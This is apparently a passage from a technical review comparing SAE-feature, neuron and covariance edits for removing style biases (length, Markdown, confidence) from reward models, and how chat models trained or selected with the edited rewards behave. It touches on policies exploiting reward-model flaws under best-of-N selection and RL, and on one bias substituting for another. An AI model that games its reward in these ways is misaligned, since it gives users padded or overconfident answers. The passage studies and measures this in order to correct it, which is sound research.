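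SteerRM and CIRM might cause similar losses, but their published results aren't detailed enough to tell. Sun and colleagues give one figure for all safety prompts, and in that figure a loss on harmless requests could cancel a gain on harmful ones. Shinoda and colleagues don't break their RM-Bench results down by domain.

Some drops in performance don't show up on RM-Bench. In *Patterning in Practice*, the reweighting that sets separate targets for each domain removed 37% of the style margin, about as much as SteerRM did in Skywork. The content margin rose by 2% and Normal accuracy by 0.6 points, but the RewardBench 2 score fell by 4.3 points.

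### What "ten features" and "2% of neurons" measure

SteerRM suppresses ten features out of about 1.3 million candidates. CIRM edits up to 21,500 neurons in GRM and 1,900 in FsfairX, which Shinoda and colleagues describe as less than 2% of all neurons. SteerRM's count is far lower, but these counts are a poor measure of how much either method changes the reward model.

Removing one SAE feature can change all 4,096 coordinates of a hidden state, because the feature's decoder direction can have a nonzero value in each. SteerRM also replaces the whole state with a reconstruction, at nearly every token and usually in three to five layers. For a 500-token response, this overwrites between 6 and 10 million numbers. CIRM overwrites at most 1,900 numbers per token in FsfairX, a model of similar size, or at most 1,900 in total if it edits only the last token.

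The denominators are just as misleading. Most SAE features are inactive at any moment. Sun and colleagues measured an average of 34 to 50 active features in the layers they use, so suppressing even one or two can remove a noticeable part of what the SAE represents. Many of CIRM's neurons, however, may depend mainly on the prompt and so barely affect a comparison.

Even within one method, the number of features edited doesn't predict how much stylistic preference is removed. URM lost 44% of its style margin when SteerRM suppressed the ten features found on URM itself, and about 85% when it suppressed the ten found on Skywork. On the Gemma models, LWR removed more stylistic preference than any of CIRM's or SteerRM's edits, although it edits no neurons or features.

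A better measure would be how much an edit changes the comparison between two responses. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards before the edit and $r_1'$ and $r_2'$ the rewards after it, the relative size of the edit is

$$\frac{\text{SD}\big[(r_1' - r_2') - (r_1 - r_2)\big]}{\text{SD}\big[r_1 - r_2\big]}$$

where SD is the standard deviation over many pairs. Adding the same amount to every reward gives zero, as it should. A value of 0.1 would mean that the typical change in a reward difference is a tenth of the spread in those differences. Neither team reports this figure, although both could compute it from the scores behind their accuracy tables.

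## Whether a learned feature isolates style better than a neuron

SteerRM removed more stylistic preference than CIRM did, but this doesn't prove that SAE features isolate style better than neurons. The two methods also differ in how they choose their targets, which tokens they edit and how strong the edit is, and their published results come from different reward models. The indirect evidence suggests that choosing between features and neurons matters less than checking how the chosen feature or neuron affects the score.

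### The argument for features

The main reason to expect features to do better is superposition, which spreads each concept over many neurons. Let $v$ be a style direction of length 1 with coordinates $v_i$. Holding a set $S$ of coordinates constant removes this share of its squared length:

$$\sum_{i \in S} v_i^2$$

If a style is spread evenly across all 4,096 neurons (coordinates) of a hidden state, removing half of it means holding 2,048 neurons constant. This also removes half of every other evenly spread concept, which could include correctness. Choosing the neurons more carefully wouldn't help, because any 2,048 would give the same result.

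A dictionary can give each concept its own direction. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096} = 0.016$, so a dictionary can hold many more than 4,096 directions with very little overlap. Projecting out one direction typically removes about 0.02% of another's squared length. Real concepts overlap more than random directions, especially when they occur together, but the potential advantage over neurons is large.

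SAE features also have a more natural "off" value than neurons do. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate concepts inside language models, cites several studies that favour setting a component to a value the model would really produce. Zero is such a value for an SAE feature, because only about 50 of the 131,072 features in SteerRM's dictionaries are active on a typical token. CIRM sets each neuron to its median, which is also a normal value for that neuron, but ordinary text may never put thousands of neurons at their medians at once.

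### The argument for neurons

The reward model computes and uses a neuron's activation, so a developer can see exactly which weights multiply it next. An SAE feature is an estimate by a separate network, whose encoder can miss a concept that is present. Editing neurons also requires no SAE and adds no reconstruction error.

The calculation for superposition assumed that style is spread evenly across the coordinates, which may not hold for some neurons. In a feed-forward block, the model applies a nonlinear function to each gate neuron separately, which can favor dedicating some of these neurons to one concept during training. This doesn't apply to the hidden state's coordinates, because later layers read the hidden state through weight matrices, which can pick out any direction as easily as a single coordinate.

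Shinoda and colleagues often selected gate and up neurons, where superposition may be less of a problem. Most of their length neurons, however, are in query projections. Attention uses queries only in dot products with other vectors, so there is little pressure to keep length in a few coordinates. Tuning selected many length neurons in GRM, as one would expect if length is widely distributed, but the tuning was too noisy to be good evidence.

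### What SteerRM's features respond to

Sun and colleagues describe five of the features their ranking found. They looked up each one on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue that shows the text that most strongly activates a feature and a label written by GPT-4o-mini.

| Layer | Strongest responses | Automatic label, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Double asterisks of any kind | Formatting or emphasis |
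| 1 | Markdown headers and code blocks in software documentation | Software installation and usage |
| 3 | Double asterisks around bold text | Key features of items or concepts |
| 3 | Underscores and asterisks used for emphasis | Data structures and functions in programming |
| 3 | Asterisks and hyphens in code comments | Programming or code syntax |

The layer 3 feature for bold text is close to what the argument for features predicts. It responds to the same symbols in a text about a company's staff and in two property listings, so it doesn't seem to depend on the subject.

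The other features isolate style less well. The layer 1 feature responds to headers and code blocks, but its strongest examples all come from software documentation, and Sun and colleagues say that it mixes formatting with coding content. Suppressing it could remove some information about the subject of the text. The feature for code comments also mixes style with content, because comments are part of a programming answer. The layer 0 feature responds to double asterisks even when they only separate paragraphs, so it would probably also respond to them in Python, where they mean "to the power of".

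This mixing did little visible harm to SteerRM's results on code. When Sun and colleagues suppressed each model's own features, accuracy on RM-Bench's code prompts rose in five of the six Llama-based models. But this accuracy is an average over the Easy, Normal and Hard splits, so a gain on Hard could hide some loss of content.

The automatic labels are a poor guide to these features, since only one of the five mentions formatting. The label for the bold feature describes where writers tend to use bold text, such as the selling points of a house. A search of the catalogue for "Markdown" would have missed most of these features, which Sun and colleagues found only by comparing matched pairs of responses. A dictionary's features may be easier to interpret than neurons, but a developer still has to read the examples.

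Even the examples show only what activates a feature most. A feature could respond strongly to bold markers and weakly to many other things, and suppressing it would remove all of those responses. The share of a feature's total activation that falls on Markdown symbols would be a better measure of isolation, but Sun and colleagues don't report it. Shinoda and colleagues describe their neurons by layer and component, not by the text that activates them, so the published work doesn't allow a comparison of how well features and neurons isolate style.

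### Why both methods find style in early layers

SteerRM's features come mostly from layers 0 to 3, and most of CIRM's neurons also lie in early layers. This agreement makes it more likely that both methods detect something real about how these models process text. It is also unsurprising, because a bold marker is itself a token, which early layers can detect, and four of CIRM's five attributes are counts of characters or symbols. Tone might be different, but Sun and colleagues don't report which layers their politeness features came from.

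The two methods agree less closely than it seems, because they examine different tokens. SteerRM (Sun et al.) skips special tokens, such as the marker that ends a response, when searching for features and when editing. CIRM records its neurons at the last token, which in a chat format is usually that end marker. SteerRM therefore detects formatting where it occurs in the text, while CIRM detects whatever style information has reached the last token.

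CIRM's result is better evidence that style units lie in early layers, because CIRM searched every layer while SteerRM searched only the first ten. But neither result is evidence that features isolate style better than neurons, or the reverse, because a unit's layer doesn't indicate what else the unit represents or how much the final score depends on it.

### Features chosen on one model and suppressed in another

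Sun and colleagues suppressed the Skywork features in five other reward models, which helps distinguish detecting a style from rewarding it. The table compares the change in RM-Bench accuracy, in percentage points, from suppressing these features with the change from suppressing each model's own ten features.

| Reward model | Easy: own | Easy: Skywork's | Normal: own | Normal: Skywork's | Hard: own | Hard: Skywork's |
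|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2 | −6.7 | −11.9 | −2.2 | −3.4 | +7.4 | +8.6 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | −5.6 | −11.2 | −0.7 | −1.1 | +7.3 | +14.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | −4.2 | −13.1 | −1.5 | −3.2 | +3.4 | +1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | −3.6 | −14.8 | −0.7 | −0.1 | +6.3 | +8.2 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | −5.5 | −37.7 | −0.2 | −10.4 | +10.3 | +28.4 |

Skywork's features raised Hard accuracy in all five models. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models share stable representations of formatting in their early layers, so a developer could reuse one set of features for all of them. This is plausible, but it isn't an advantage over neurons. All five models descend from Llama-3.1-8B, and fine-tuning changes a model's weights without rearranging them, so a neuron in Skywork has a counterpart at the same position in Tulu. A set of neurons might therefore transfer just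 as well, though nobody seems to have tested this. CIRM's two models couldn't be used for the test because one derives from Gemma 2 and the other from Llama 3.

Reusing Skywork's features also did more damage, lowering overall accuracy in four of the five models. They lowered Easy accuracy more than the model's own features did in every model, and raised Hard accuracy more in four of the five. This is surprising because the ranking picks the features that respond most reliably to Markdown in a given model. If reliable detection meant a strong influence on the score, each model's own features should have changed its accuracy the most. Some of the difference could come from reconstruction, because the two sets of features may lie in different layers.

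A feature's effect on a comparison depends on two quantities. One is how much its activation differs between the two responses, $\Delta z_j$, and the other is how strongly the reward responds to that activation, $g_j$. For a small change, suppressing the feature changes the difference in reward by about

$$-\, g_j\, \Delta z_j$$

Suppose a list feature's activation differs between two responses by $\Delta z_j = 0.5$ in both Skywork and Tulu. If $g_j$ is 0.4 in one model and 2 in the other, suppressing the feature shifts the comparison by 0.2 points in the first and 1 point in the second. Models with a common ancestor probably have similar values of $\Delta z_j$, but each learned its own $g_j$ from its preference data. Sun and colleagues explain Tulu's losses similarly. SteerRM's ranking and CIRM's correlations both leave out $g_j$, so they are better at finding where a model detects style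 than what makes it reward style.

### Reading a style and removing it

A direction that detects style perfectly may still be the wrong direction for an edit. Suppose each unit of style adds $(1, 0)$ to a two-coordinate hidden state, and each unit of content adds $(1, 1)$. A response with style $s$ and content $c$ then has the state $(s + c,\; c)$. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives $s$ exactly, so the direction for reading style is $(1, -1)$, even though style is added along $(1, 0)$.

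If the reward head is $(1, 1)$, the reward is $s + 2c$. The reading direction, $(1, -1)$, is perpendicular to the reward head, so projecting it out changes nothing. To remove style, the edit has to project out the writing direction, $(1, 0)$, which is the direction that style adds to the state. This leaves a reward head of $(0, 1)$, and the reward becomes $c$.

In an SAE, the encoder computes how active a feature is, and the decoder vector is what the feature adds to the reconstructed hidden state, so the decoder vector should be the better direction to edit along. *BiasReducer* usually edits along the covariance between the hidden state and the attribute's entry. To test the alternative, it keeps the same attribute but edits along the decoder vector for that entry. The table gives the average gain across five reward models, in percentage points.

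| Direction | RM-Bench Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | 6.2 | 15.7 | 6.0 |
| Decoder | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The decoder edits mostly had no effect. In InternLM2-7B, they changed accuracy by at most 0.05 points on any of the three benchmarks, evidently because the reward head had little weight along these vectors. The exception was Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, which gained about two points on each benchmark. On JudgeBiasBench, its decoder edit produced a gain of 1.9 points, compared with 1.3 for the covariance edit.

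BiasReducer's dictionary training may explain why the decoder vectors work so badly. The three loss terms that tie an entry to an attribute act only on the encoder. The decoder learns only to rebuild the input from all the active entries together. Because half of the entries are active, several may carry information about length, so the decoder vector of the entry tied to length needs to add only what the others leave out.

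The covariance direction includes these other contributions. If the decoder rebuilt the hidden state perfectly as $h = \sum_b z_b V_b$, where $V_b$ is the decoder vector for entry $b$, then

$$\text{Cov}(h, z_a) = \sum_b \text{Cov}(z_b, z_a)\, V_b$$

This sum contains the decoder vector of every entry that varies with attribute $a$, weighted by how closely the entry varies with it. Editing along $V_a$ alone uses one term. Length is then spread over many entries, much as superposition spreads a concept over many neurons, so a dictionary doesn't automatically solve the problem. The sum can also include entries for good content, so part of the larger gain may come from penalising style.

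SteerRM also removes features along their decoder directions, and it did raise Hard accuracy. Both results can be right because the dictionaries differ so much. SteerRM's dictionaries have 32 entries per hidden-state coordinate, with about 50 entries active at a time. BiasReducer's has one entry per 16 coordinates, or 128 to 256 in total, with half active. The argument from superposition requires more directions than coordinates, so BiasReducer's dictionary is too small to test it. Its decoder result is evidence against small, dense dictionaries more than against SAEs in general.

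### Whether a better detector makes a better edit

*BiasReducer* also compares its supervised dictionary with an ordinary SAE of the same size, trained on the same preference pairs. After training the ordinary SAE, the team matched each attribute to the entry that correlated with it most. The average correlation on held-out data was 0.26, compared with 0.55 for the supervised dictionary. Even a correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30% of an attribute's variation.

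The team used the same procedure to turn both dictionaries into edits, so the comparison shows whether the better detector also gave the better edit. The table shows the average gains, in points, when the method could combine several edits. The middle row is for a dictionary trained without the behavioural term, which ties each entry to natural differences such as word count.

| Dictionary | Correlation with the attribute | RM-Bench Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
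|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full supervision | 0.55 | 8.3 | 18.0 | 6.9 |
| Without the behavioural term | 0.17 | 7.1 | 13.7 | 2.8 |
| No supervision | 0.26 | 5.0 | 7.4 | 1.1 |

Full supervision gave the largest gains, but correlation alone doesn't explain how the three dictionaries ranked. The dictionary without the behavioural term had the lowest correlation, yet its edits did clearly better than the ordinary SAE's on all three benchmarks. In GRM-Llama3.2-3B, the ordinary SAE's entries had a lower correlation than those trained with full supervision (0.29 against 0.53), but its best single edit gained more on RM-Bench Hard (9.1 points against 4.0) and Arena-StyleConflict (10.5 against 6.0).

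An accurately named entry seems to matter most on JudgeBiasBench, which has a separate subset for each kind of bias, such as length or sycophancy. BiasReducer chooses its edits separately for each subset, so an edit that removes the wrong attribute is unlikely to help much. On RM-Bench Hard and Arena-StyleConflict, several aspects of style vary together, so an edit based on a misnamed entry may still help.

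These experiments don't include a comparison with neurons, although the method would allow one. The covariance formula needs only one number per response that tracks the attribute. This could be the activation of the best neuron or the best SAE feature or, for length, the word count, which measures length exactly and requires no dictionary. If a covariance edit based on word count worked as well as the current length edit, the learned feature would be unnecessary for length and useful only for attributes that are hard to count, such as confidence.

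### Tests on ordinary language models

Mueller and colleagues compare features and neurons directly, but in models that predict text rather than score it. Their benchmark, MIB, tests whether a method can find the part of a hidden vector that represents one variable and change that variable without changing anything else.

One of the tasks, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe, involves facts about cities. Suppose that a model reads a prompt about Paris, and that a second prompt is about Tokyo. A method first translates both hidden vectors, $h$ and $h^*$, into its own features using a function $F$. It then replaces the features it has chosen for "continent", a set $S$, with their values from the Tokyo prompt, and translates the result back:

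$$z = F(h), \qquad z_S \leftarrow F(h^*)_S, \qquad h' = F^{-1}(z)$$

If the method has isolated the variable, the model should now place Paris in Asia but still answer that its people speak French. $F$ is the encoder for an SAE, while for neurons it leaves the vector unchanged and the method just chooses coordinates.

SAE features did no better than neurons on this test. The best method was distributed alignment search (DAS), a supervised method that learns its directions from examples of what each replacement should do to the model's answer. Mueller and colleagues conclude that supervised methods find better features, and that SAEs don't improve on neurons.

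Supervised methods improved further in a later competition on the same benchmark. Arad and colleagues report that one team made significant gains by mapping hidden vectors to a few dimensions and using nonlinear functions. This is some evidence that a single linear direction isn't always enough, a problem Fein and colleagues also had when handling length in their smallest Skywork model.

*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) had already found a similar weakness in a simpler setting, using artificial languages whose exact rules determined which concepts a model had to learn. The SAEs found features with clear meanings, but changing those features didn't have the intended effects. Changing the training objective to account for causal effects produced features with predictable effects. Riggs and Brinkmann's proposal to penalise errors in the reward difference would apply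 the same idea to reward models.

MIB's result is relevant to reward models partly because its language models include the two from which SteerRM's test models derive. All but one of those test models derive from Llama-3.1 8B, and the other derives from Gemma-2 2B. MIB's test also requires changing one property without changing the others, as a style edit does.

Several differences limit the comparison. MIB's variables have definite values, such as a continent or the letter of the correct answer, while length and confidence vary by degrees and build up over a whole response. MIB also replaces one value with another, whereas SteerRM and CIRM remove the variation entirely. Arad and colleagues explain that a neuron in MIB is any coordinate of a hidden vector, whether or not a nonlinear function produced it. Many of CIRM's neurons are gate neurons, which may isolate concepts better, so MIB's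 results could understate how well neurons work. They could also understate how well SAEs work for Markdown. Double asterisks are common in web text, so a dictionary is likely to have a feature for them, but it is less likely to have one for the position of the correct answer in a list.

In reward models, the ETH Zürich team's score correction repaired more flipped rankings with SAE features than with raw hidden states. But each version combined all its inputs with learned weights, so the result doesn't show that any single feature isolates a style better than a single neuron.

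Together, these tests favour SAE features most clearly for Markdown, where a few symbols mark the style and a dictionary probably has a feature for each symbol. Supervised directions work better for tone and length, and a developer with matched pairs of responses can find these directions without using a sparse dictionary or individual neurons.

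## What happens when the edited reward model trains or selects

Benchmarks of fixed response pairs can't show whether a less biased reward leads to less stylised answers, because training pushes the model towards whatever the reward still favours, including responses unlike any in the benchmark. Published training results exist for two of the editing methods, and they differ. Chat models trained with BiasReducer's edited reward wrote shorter, less padded answers. Training with CIRM's edited reward barely changed the models' style, although their win rates rose. *Reward Bias Substitution*, an ICML 2026 paper, argues that removing one preference can bring out another.

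### Training on labels from CIRM

Shinoda and colleagues used reward models with CIRM's neuron edit to label training data. For each of about 60,000 prompts, the edited model picked the best and worst of five responses that Llama-3-8B-Instruct or Gemma-2-9B-it had written. The team then trained each chat model on its own labelled responses using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model during training. For a preferred response $y^w$ and a dispreferred response $y^l$, DPO minimises

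$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{\pi(y^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w)} - \log \frac{\pi(y^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the chat model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ its starting version. The loss doesn't include the rewards themselves, so the edit matters only where it changes which of the five responses scores highest or lowest.

The team tested the trained models on three benchmarks. In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo compares the chat model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's own. The length-controlled win rate estimates how often the chat model would win if both answers were equally long. In MT-Bench, GPT-4o rates answers from 1 to 10. The multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA used here measures how much probability the chat model gives to the true answers in a fixed list. Each arrow in the table goes from the result of training on the unedited reward model's labels to the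 result of training on the edited model's labels.

| Chat model, labels from | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Win rate (%) | Answer length | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GRM | 37.5 → 41.9 | 47.5 → 50.1 | 2,193 → 2,201 | 7.45 → 7.53 | 58.5 → 59.5 |
| Llama, FsfairX | 37.8 → 39.5 | 49.7 → 51.2 | 2,368 → 2,345 | 7.64 → 7.62 | 59.2 → 58.9 |
| Gemma, GRM | 58.8 → 59.2 | 57.2 → 56.6 | 1,779 → 1,739 | 8.01 → 7.89 | 62.8 → 63.1 |
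| Gemma, FsfairX | 55.3 → 57.8 | 58.6 → 60.5 | 1,931 → 1,923 | 8.07 → 8.15 | 60.0 → 60.4 |

The length-controlled win rate rose in all four settings, by 2.2 points on average. But Gemma's raw win rate and MT-Bench score fell slightly with GRM's labels, and Llama's MT-Bench score fell slightly with FsfairX's. Shinoda and colleagues nonetheless describe the improvement as consistent and free of trade-offs. The TruthfulQA changes are small, and they don't show whether the chat model's written answers became more truthful, because the model writes nothing in this test.

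The team also emphasise that the small edited reward models train chat models about as well as INF, a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The edit explains only part of this result, because for Llama the unedited FsfairX already matched INF on raw win rate (49.7% against 49.6%) and beat it on MT-Bench (7.64 against 7.42). It did trail INF on length-controlled win rate (37.8% against 40.6%).

### Whether less style caused the gains

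If CIRM improved the chat models by removing stylistic preference, the edited labels should favour style less often. After the edit, GRM labelled the longer response as preferred in 51.7% of pairs, down from 54.9%, and the response with more exclamation marks in 61.9%, down from 67.6%. The share for bold text hardly changed (65.3% to 65.0%).

After the edit, FsfairX's labels favored the longer response in 63.4% of pairs, up from 63.2%. The shares for paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text also rose slightly, and only the share for word overlap fell. Both chat models trained on these labels still had higher win rates, so weaker preferences for the measured styles can't explain the gains.

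Chance could explain much of these differences in win rate. Shinoda and colleagues report no error bars and no repeated training runs. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, even before allowing for variation between training runs. Only Llama's 4.4-point gain with GRM's labels is clearly larger than that.

An experiment in the same paper suggests how much the results can vary. The team retrained Llama on FsfairX's labels five times, each time leaving one of the five attributes out of the edit. The length-controlled win rate ranged from 37.1% to 40.0%, and the MT-Bench score from 7.29 to 7.81. Leaving out exclamation marks means editing at most 100 fewer of FsfairX's 2.2 million neurons, but the win rate fell by 2.4 points, to below its value without any edit. It seems more likely that small changes in the labels shift the result by a couple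 of points in either direction than that those neurons are unusually important.

Four gains out of four would happen by chance only one time in 16, so the edit may still have a real benefit. That benefit could come from label changes unrelated to the five measured attributes. To help separate these explanations, one could label the same responses while holding a random set of neurons fixed, and repeat each training run with several seeds.

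The trained models' answers are a more direct test of whether the edit reduces style. Before DPO, Gemma averaged 1,323 characters per MT-Bench answer. DPO raised this to 1,538 with the unedited GRM's labels and to 1,511 with the edited model's labels. The edit therefore prevented only about an eighth of the growth in length and about a sixth of the growth in double asterisks, but nearly all of the growth in paragraph breaks. With FsfairX, the edit made almost no difference to length (1,612 against 1,611 characters).

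The length penalty had a much larger effect on both labels and answers. With GRM, it reversed the preference for longer responses, so that the longer response was preferred in only 25.7% of pairs. Gemma's MT-Bench answers then averaged 1,194 characters, fewer than before DPO. In all four settings, the penalty gave a higher length-controlled win rate than CIRM but a lower raw win rate than the unedited reward model. The raw win rate is hard to interpret because GPT-4 Turbo also tends to favour longer answers, which is why AlpacaEval has a length-controlled version.

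The penalty also increased Gemma's use of exclamation marks with GRM's labels, from an average of 0.50 per answer to 0.66. This could be one stylistic habit growing as another shrinks, but the change is small, the benchmark is short, and the increase didn't occur with FsfairX.

### Selection and training with BiasReducer

*BiasReducer* tests its edit to the reward head in selection and reinforcement learning, with RM-Mistral-7B as the reward model and Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the chat models. Claude Sonnet 5 rates the quality of each answer from 1 to 10, with instructions not to reward length, Markdown or a confident tone. It also marks whether each answer is verbose, sycophantic or more confident than its reasoning justifies, using a separate prompt.

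In best-of-N selection, the original and edited reward models select from the same pool of responses, so the edit can change only which response is selected. The table compares the responses selected by the original model with those selected by BiasReducer-M, the version that combines several edits.

| Chat model | N | Verbose (%) | Words | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 65 → 55 | 246 → 221 | 4.84 → 4.97 |
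| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 64 → 55 | 253 → 220 | 4.82 → 4.85 |
| Qwen3-4B | 256 | 65 → 59 | 265 → 228 | 4.96 → 4.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16 | 70 → 57 | 263 → 225 | 4.16 → 4.39 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 | 72 → 57 | 263 → 218 | 4.54 → 4.58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 256 | 74 → 62 | 267 → 225 | 4.43 → 4.49 |

Selecting with the edited reward produced shorter answers in every case, with no loss of judged quality. A larger N makes it more likely that one of the candidate responses exploits the reward model's remaining flaws. With the edited reward, the share of verbose answers rose by four to five percentage points between N = 64 and N = 256, but it stayed below the share with the original reward.

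For reinforcement learning, the team used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The chat model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and GRPO in its usual form compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. The two runs for each chat model differ only in the reward head. The table shows the results on 100 held-out prompts after 80 rounds of training.

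| Chat model | Reward used for training | Quality | Verbose (%) | Sycophantic (%) | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (starting model) | 4.24 | 53 | 6 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 74 | 8 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 58 | 4 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (starting model) | 3.85 | 66 | 6 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 70 | 11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 55 | 3 | 291 |

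This is the best published evidence that an internal edit can make trained answers less stylised. Qwen's answers grew by 57 words after training with the original reward and by 11 after training with the edited one. The edit can also reduce the spread of the rewards, which might weaken training, but GRPO largely cancels this effect by dividing by the standard deviation. Weaker training also wouldn't explain why Llama's answers became shorter than before training.

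Llama's shorter answers may reflect a new preference for brevity in the edited reward model. BiasReducer can use a strength $\lambda$ of up to 2, and a strength above 1 reverses the original preference. With another reward model, it used a strength of 1.5 for length on Arena-StyleConflict. *BiasReducer* doesn't give the strengths for the training runs, so the edited reward may be neutral about length or may penalise it.

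The evidence comes from only one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. Of the paper's five reward models, it had the lowest accuracy on Arena-StyleConflict before the edit and improved the most afterwards, so a less biased model would probably benefit less.

The team report no error bars for these runs. With 100 prompts, the standard error of the difference between 74% and 58% is about 7 points if the two sets of judgements are independent, so the fall in verbosity is probably real. Each sycophancy figure is based on a handful of answers. Nobody checked Claude's quality ratings against human ratings in this test, and a difference of 0.24 points on a ten-point scale could easily be noise. The word counts, which don't depend on Claude's judgements, are consistent with its verdicts on verbosity.

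The paper gives no results for unsupported confidence, although the judge's prompt covers it. This is unfortunate because confidence is the preference that grew in the main experiment of *Reward Bias Substitution*.

### How removing one preference can bring out another

*Reward Bias Substitution* starts from a standard result about RLHF. If training fully maximises the reward $r$ minus the KL penalty, the trained chat model is

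$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x, y) / \beta\big)$$

The trained model depends on the starting model as well as the reward. If the starting model's confident answers tend to be short, rewarding length also makes answers less confident.

The paper works this out for a simple case. Suppose that length, confidence and quality each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the starting model's responses, and that their joint distribution is normal. The reward gives them weights of $a$, $b$ and $w$. Length has a correlation of $\rho$ with confidence and $\kappa$ with quality, while confidence and quality are uncorrelated. After training, the averages are

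$$\text{confidence} = \frac{b + \rho a}{\beta} \qquad \text{quality} = \frac{w + \kappa a}{\beta}$$

An edit that removes the reward for length sets $a$ to zero, so average confidence changes by $-\rho a / \beta$ and average quality by $-\kappa a / \beta$. If $a = 1$, $b = 0.5$, $w = 1$, $\beta = 1$, $\rho = -0.5$ and $\kappa = 0.3$, training with the original reward raises quality to 1.3 and leaves confidence at 0, because the preference for length cancels the effect of the 0.5 weight on confidence. Training with the edited reward raises confidence to 0.5 and quality only to 1.0.

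The paper classifies the outcome of an edit by comparing the chat model trained with the edited reward to the one trained with the original reward:

| Change in true quality | Other unwanted styles stay the same | Another unwanted style changes |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Success | Contaminated success |
| Same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Lower | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

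It then proves that no score computed on a fixed test set can reliably distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even when the true quality of every response is known. The proof keeps the reward model, the edit and the test set the same and changes only the starting chat model. RM-Bench accuracy would be identical in all four cases because it doesn't depend on the chat model.

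This theorem makes no assumption about how an edit works, so it applies to every internal edit. It shows that an edit can do well on RM-Bench and still lead to a bad training outcome, but not how often this happens. A second theorem states that measuring quality and the other styles before and after training is enough to identify the outcome. This is almost true by definition, because the paper defines the outcomes by those same measurements. Still, the paper gives useful practical advice, which is to test an edit with at least two starting models from different families and to track length, confidence and sycophancy in the trained models' answers.

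### A length penalty that made a chat model overconfident

To look for substitution in practice, the team trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using GRPO, with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model. They subtracted a length penalty from the reward:

$$r' = r - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

They ran four seeds at each of three penalty strengths, $\lambda = 0$, 4 and 8. The table compares the averages at $\lambda = 0$ (no penalty) and $\lambda = 8$.

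| Measure | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC, chance = 0.5) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with written answers | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, and any change in sycophancy wasn't statistically significant. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the damage. The run would have seemed successful if only length and MMLU accuracy had been measured.

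The experiment shows that a length penalty can harm a chat model in ways that its designer might not check, but it is weaker evidence about removing a preference. Fein and colleagues found that this reward model already penalised padded answers to mathematics questions, so it may have had no preference for length to remove. At $\lambda = 8$, a hundred extra tokens lower the reward by eight points, which adds a strong preference for brevity. An edit that stops once the preference reaches zero might do much less harm. HARVE and BiasReducer can both reverse a preference, so they are closer to what the team tested.

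The results also don't establish that rising confidence caused the loss of accuracy. Confidence rose by only 0.04, while TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points. A chat model pushed toward brevity may leave out facts or reasoning that it needs to answer correctly. Either way, the result counts as harmful substitution under the paper's classification, because that category requires only that another style changed and quality fell.

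Sycophancy could shift in a similar way. The team analysed 14,375 responses from eight chat models to Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after controlling for model and prompt. An edit that makes training favour shorter answers might therefore also make it favour flattering ones. In BiasReducer's runs, however, length and sycophancy both fell, possibly because BiasReducer-M can edit several attributes at once.

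### Published corrections under best-of-N selection

The team also retested two published corrections on five reward models. The first was locally weighted regression (LWR), the length correction of Huang and colleagues. On AlpacaEval, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length across all prompts combined from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt, and *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that the bias returned in these comparisons for three of the four newer reward models.

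After the correction, the direction of the length bias depended on the data. Within AlpacaEval prompts, all four newer models preferred shorter answers, and three had a stronger length bias than before. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five models preferred longer answers. The length-controlled win rate fell in two cases and rose in two others, and GSM8K accuracy fell by 3.6 points in one case.

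Pooling the prompts could explain both the new bias and LWR's overshoot on RM-Bench with FsfairX. A trend across all prompts partly reflects differences between prompts, so subtracting it can create a length preference between two answers to the same question. Measuring the correlation within each prompt would reveal this problem before training, so the problem isn't purely a result of optimisation.

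The second correction, mechanistic reward shaping, is the projection method of Fein and colleagues. It did better than the first: best-of-N selection with the edited reward improved true quality for four of the five reward models and lowered it for one. Three researchers worked on both papers, so this isn't an independent test. The team also didn't measure whether confidence or sycophancy changed, so it's unclear whether the four improvements were clean or contaminated successes.

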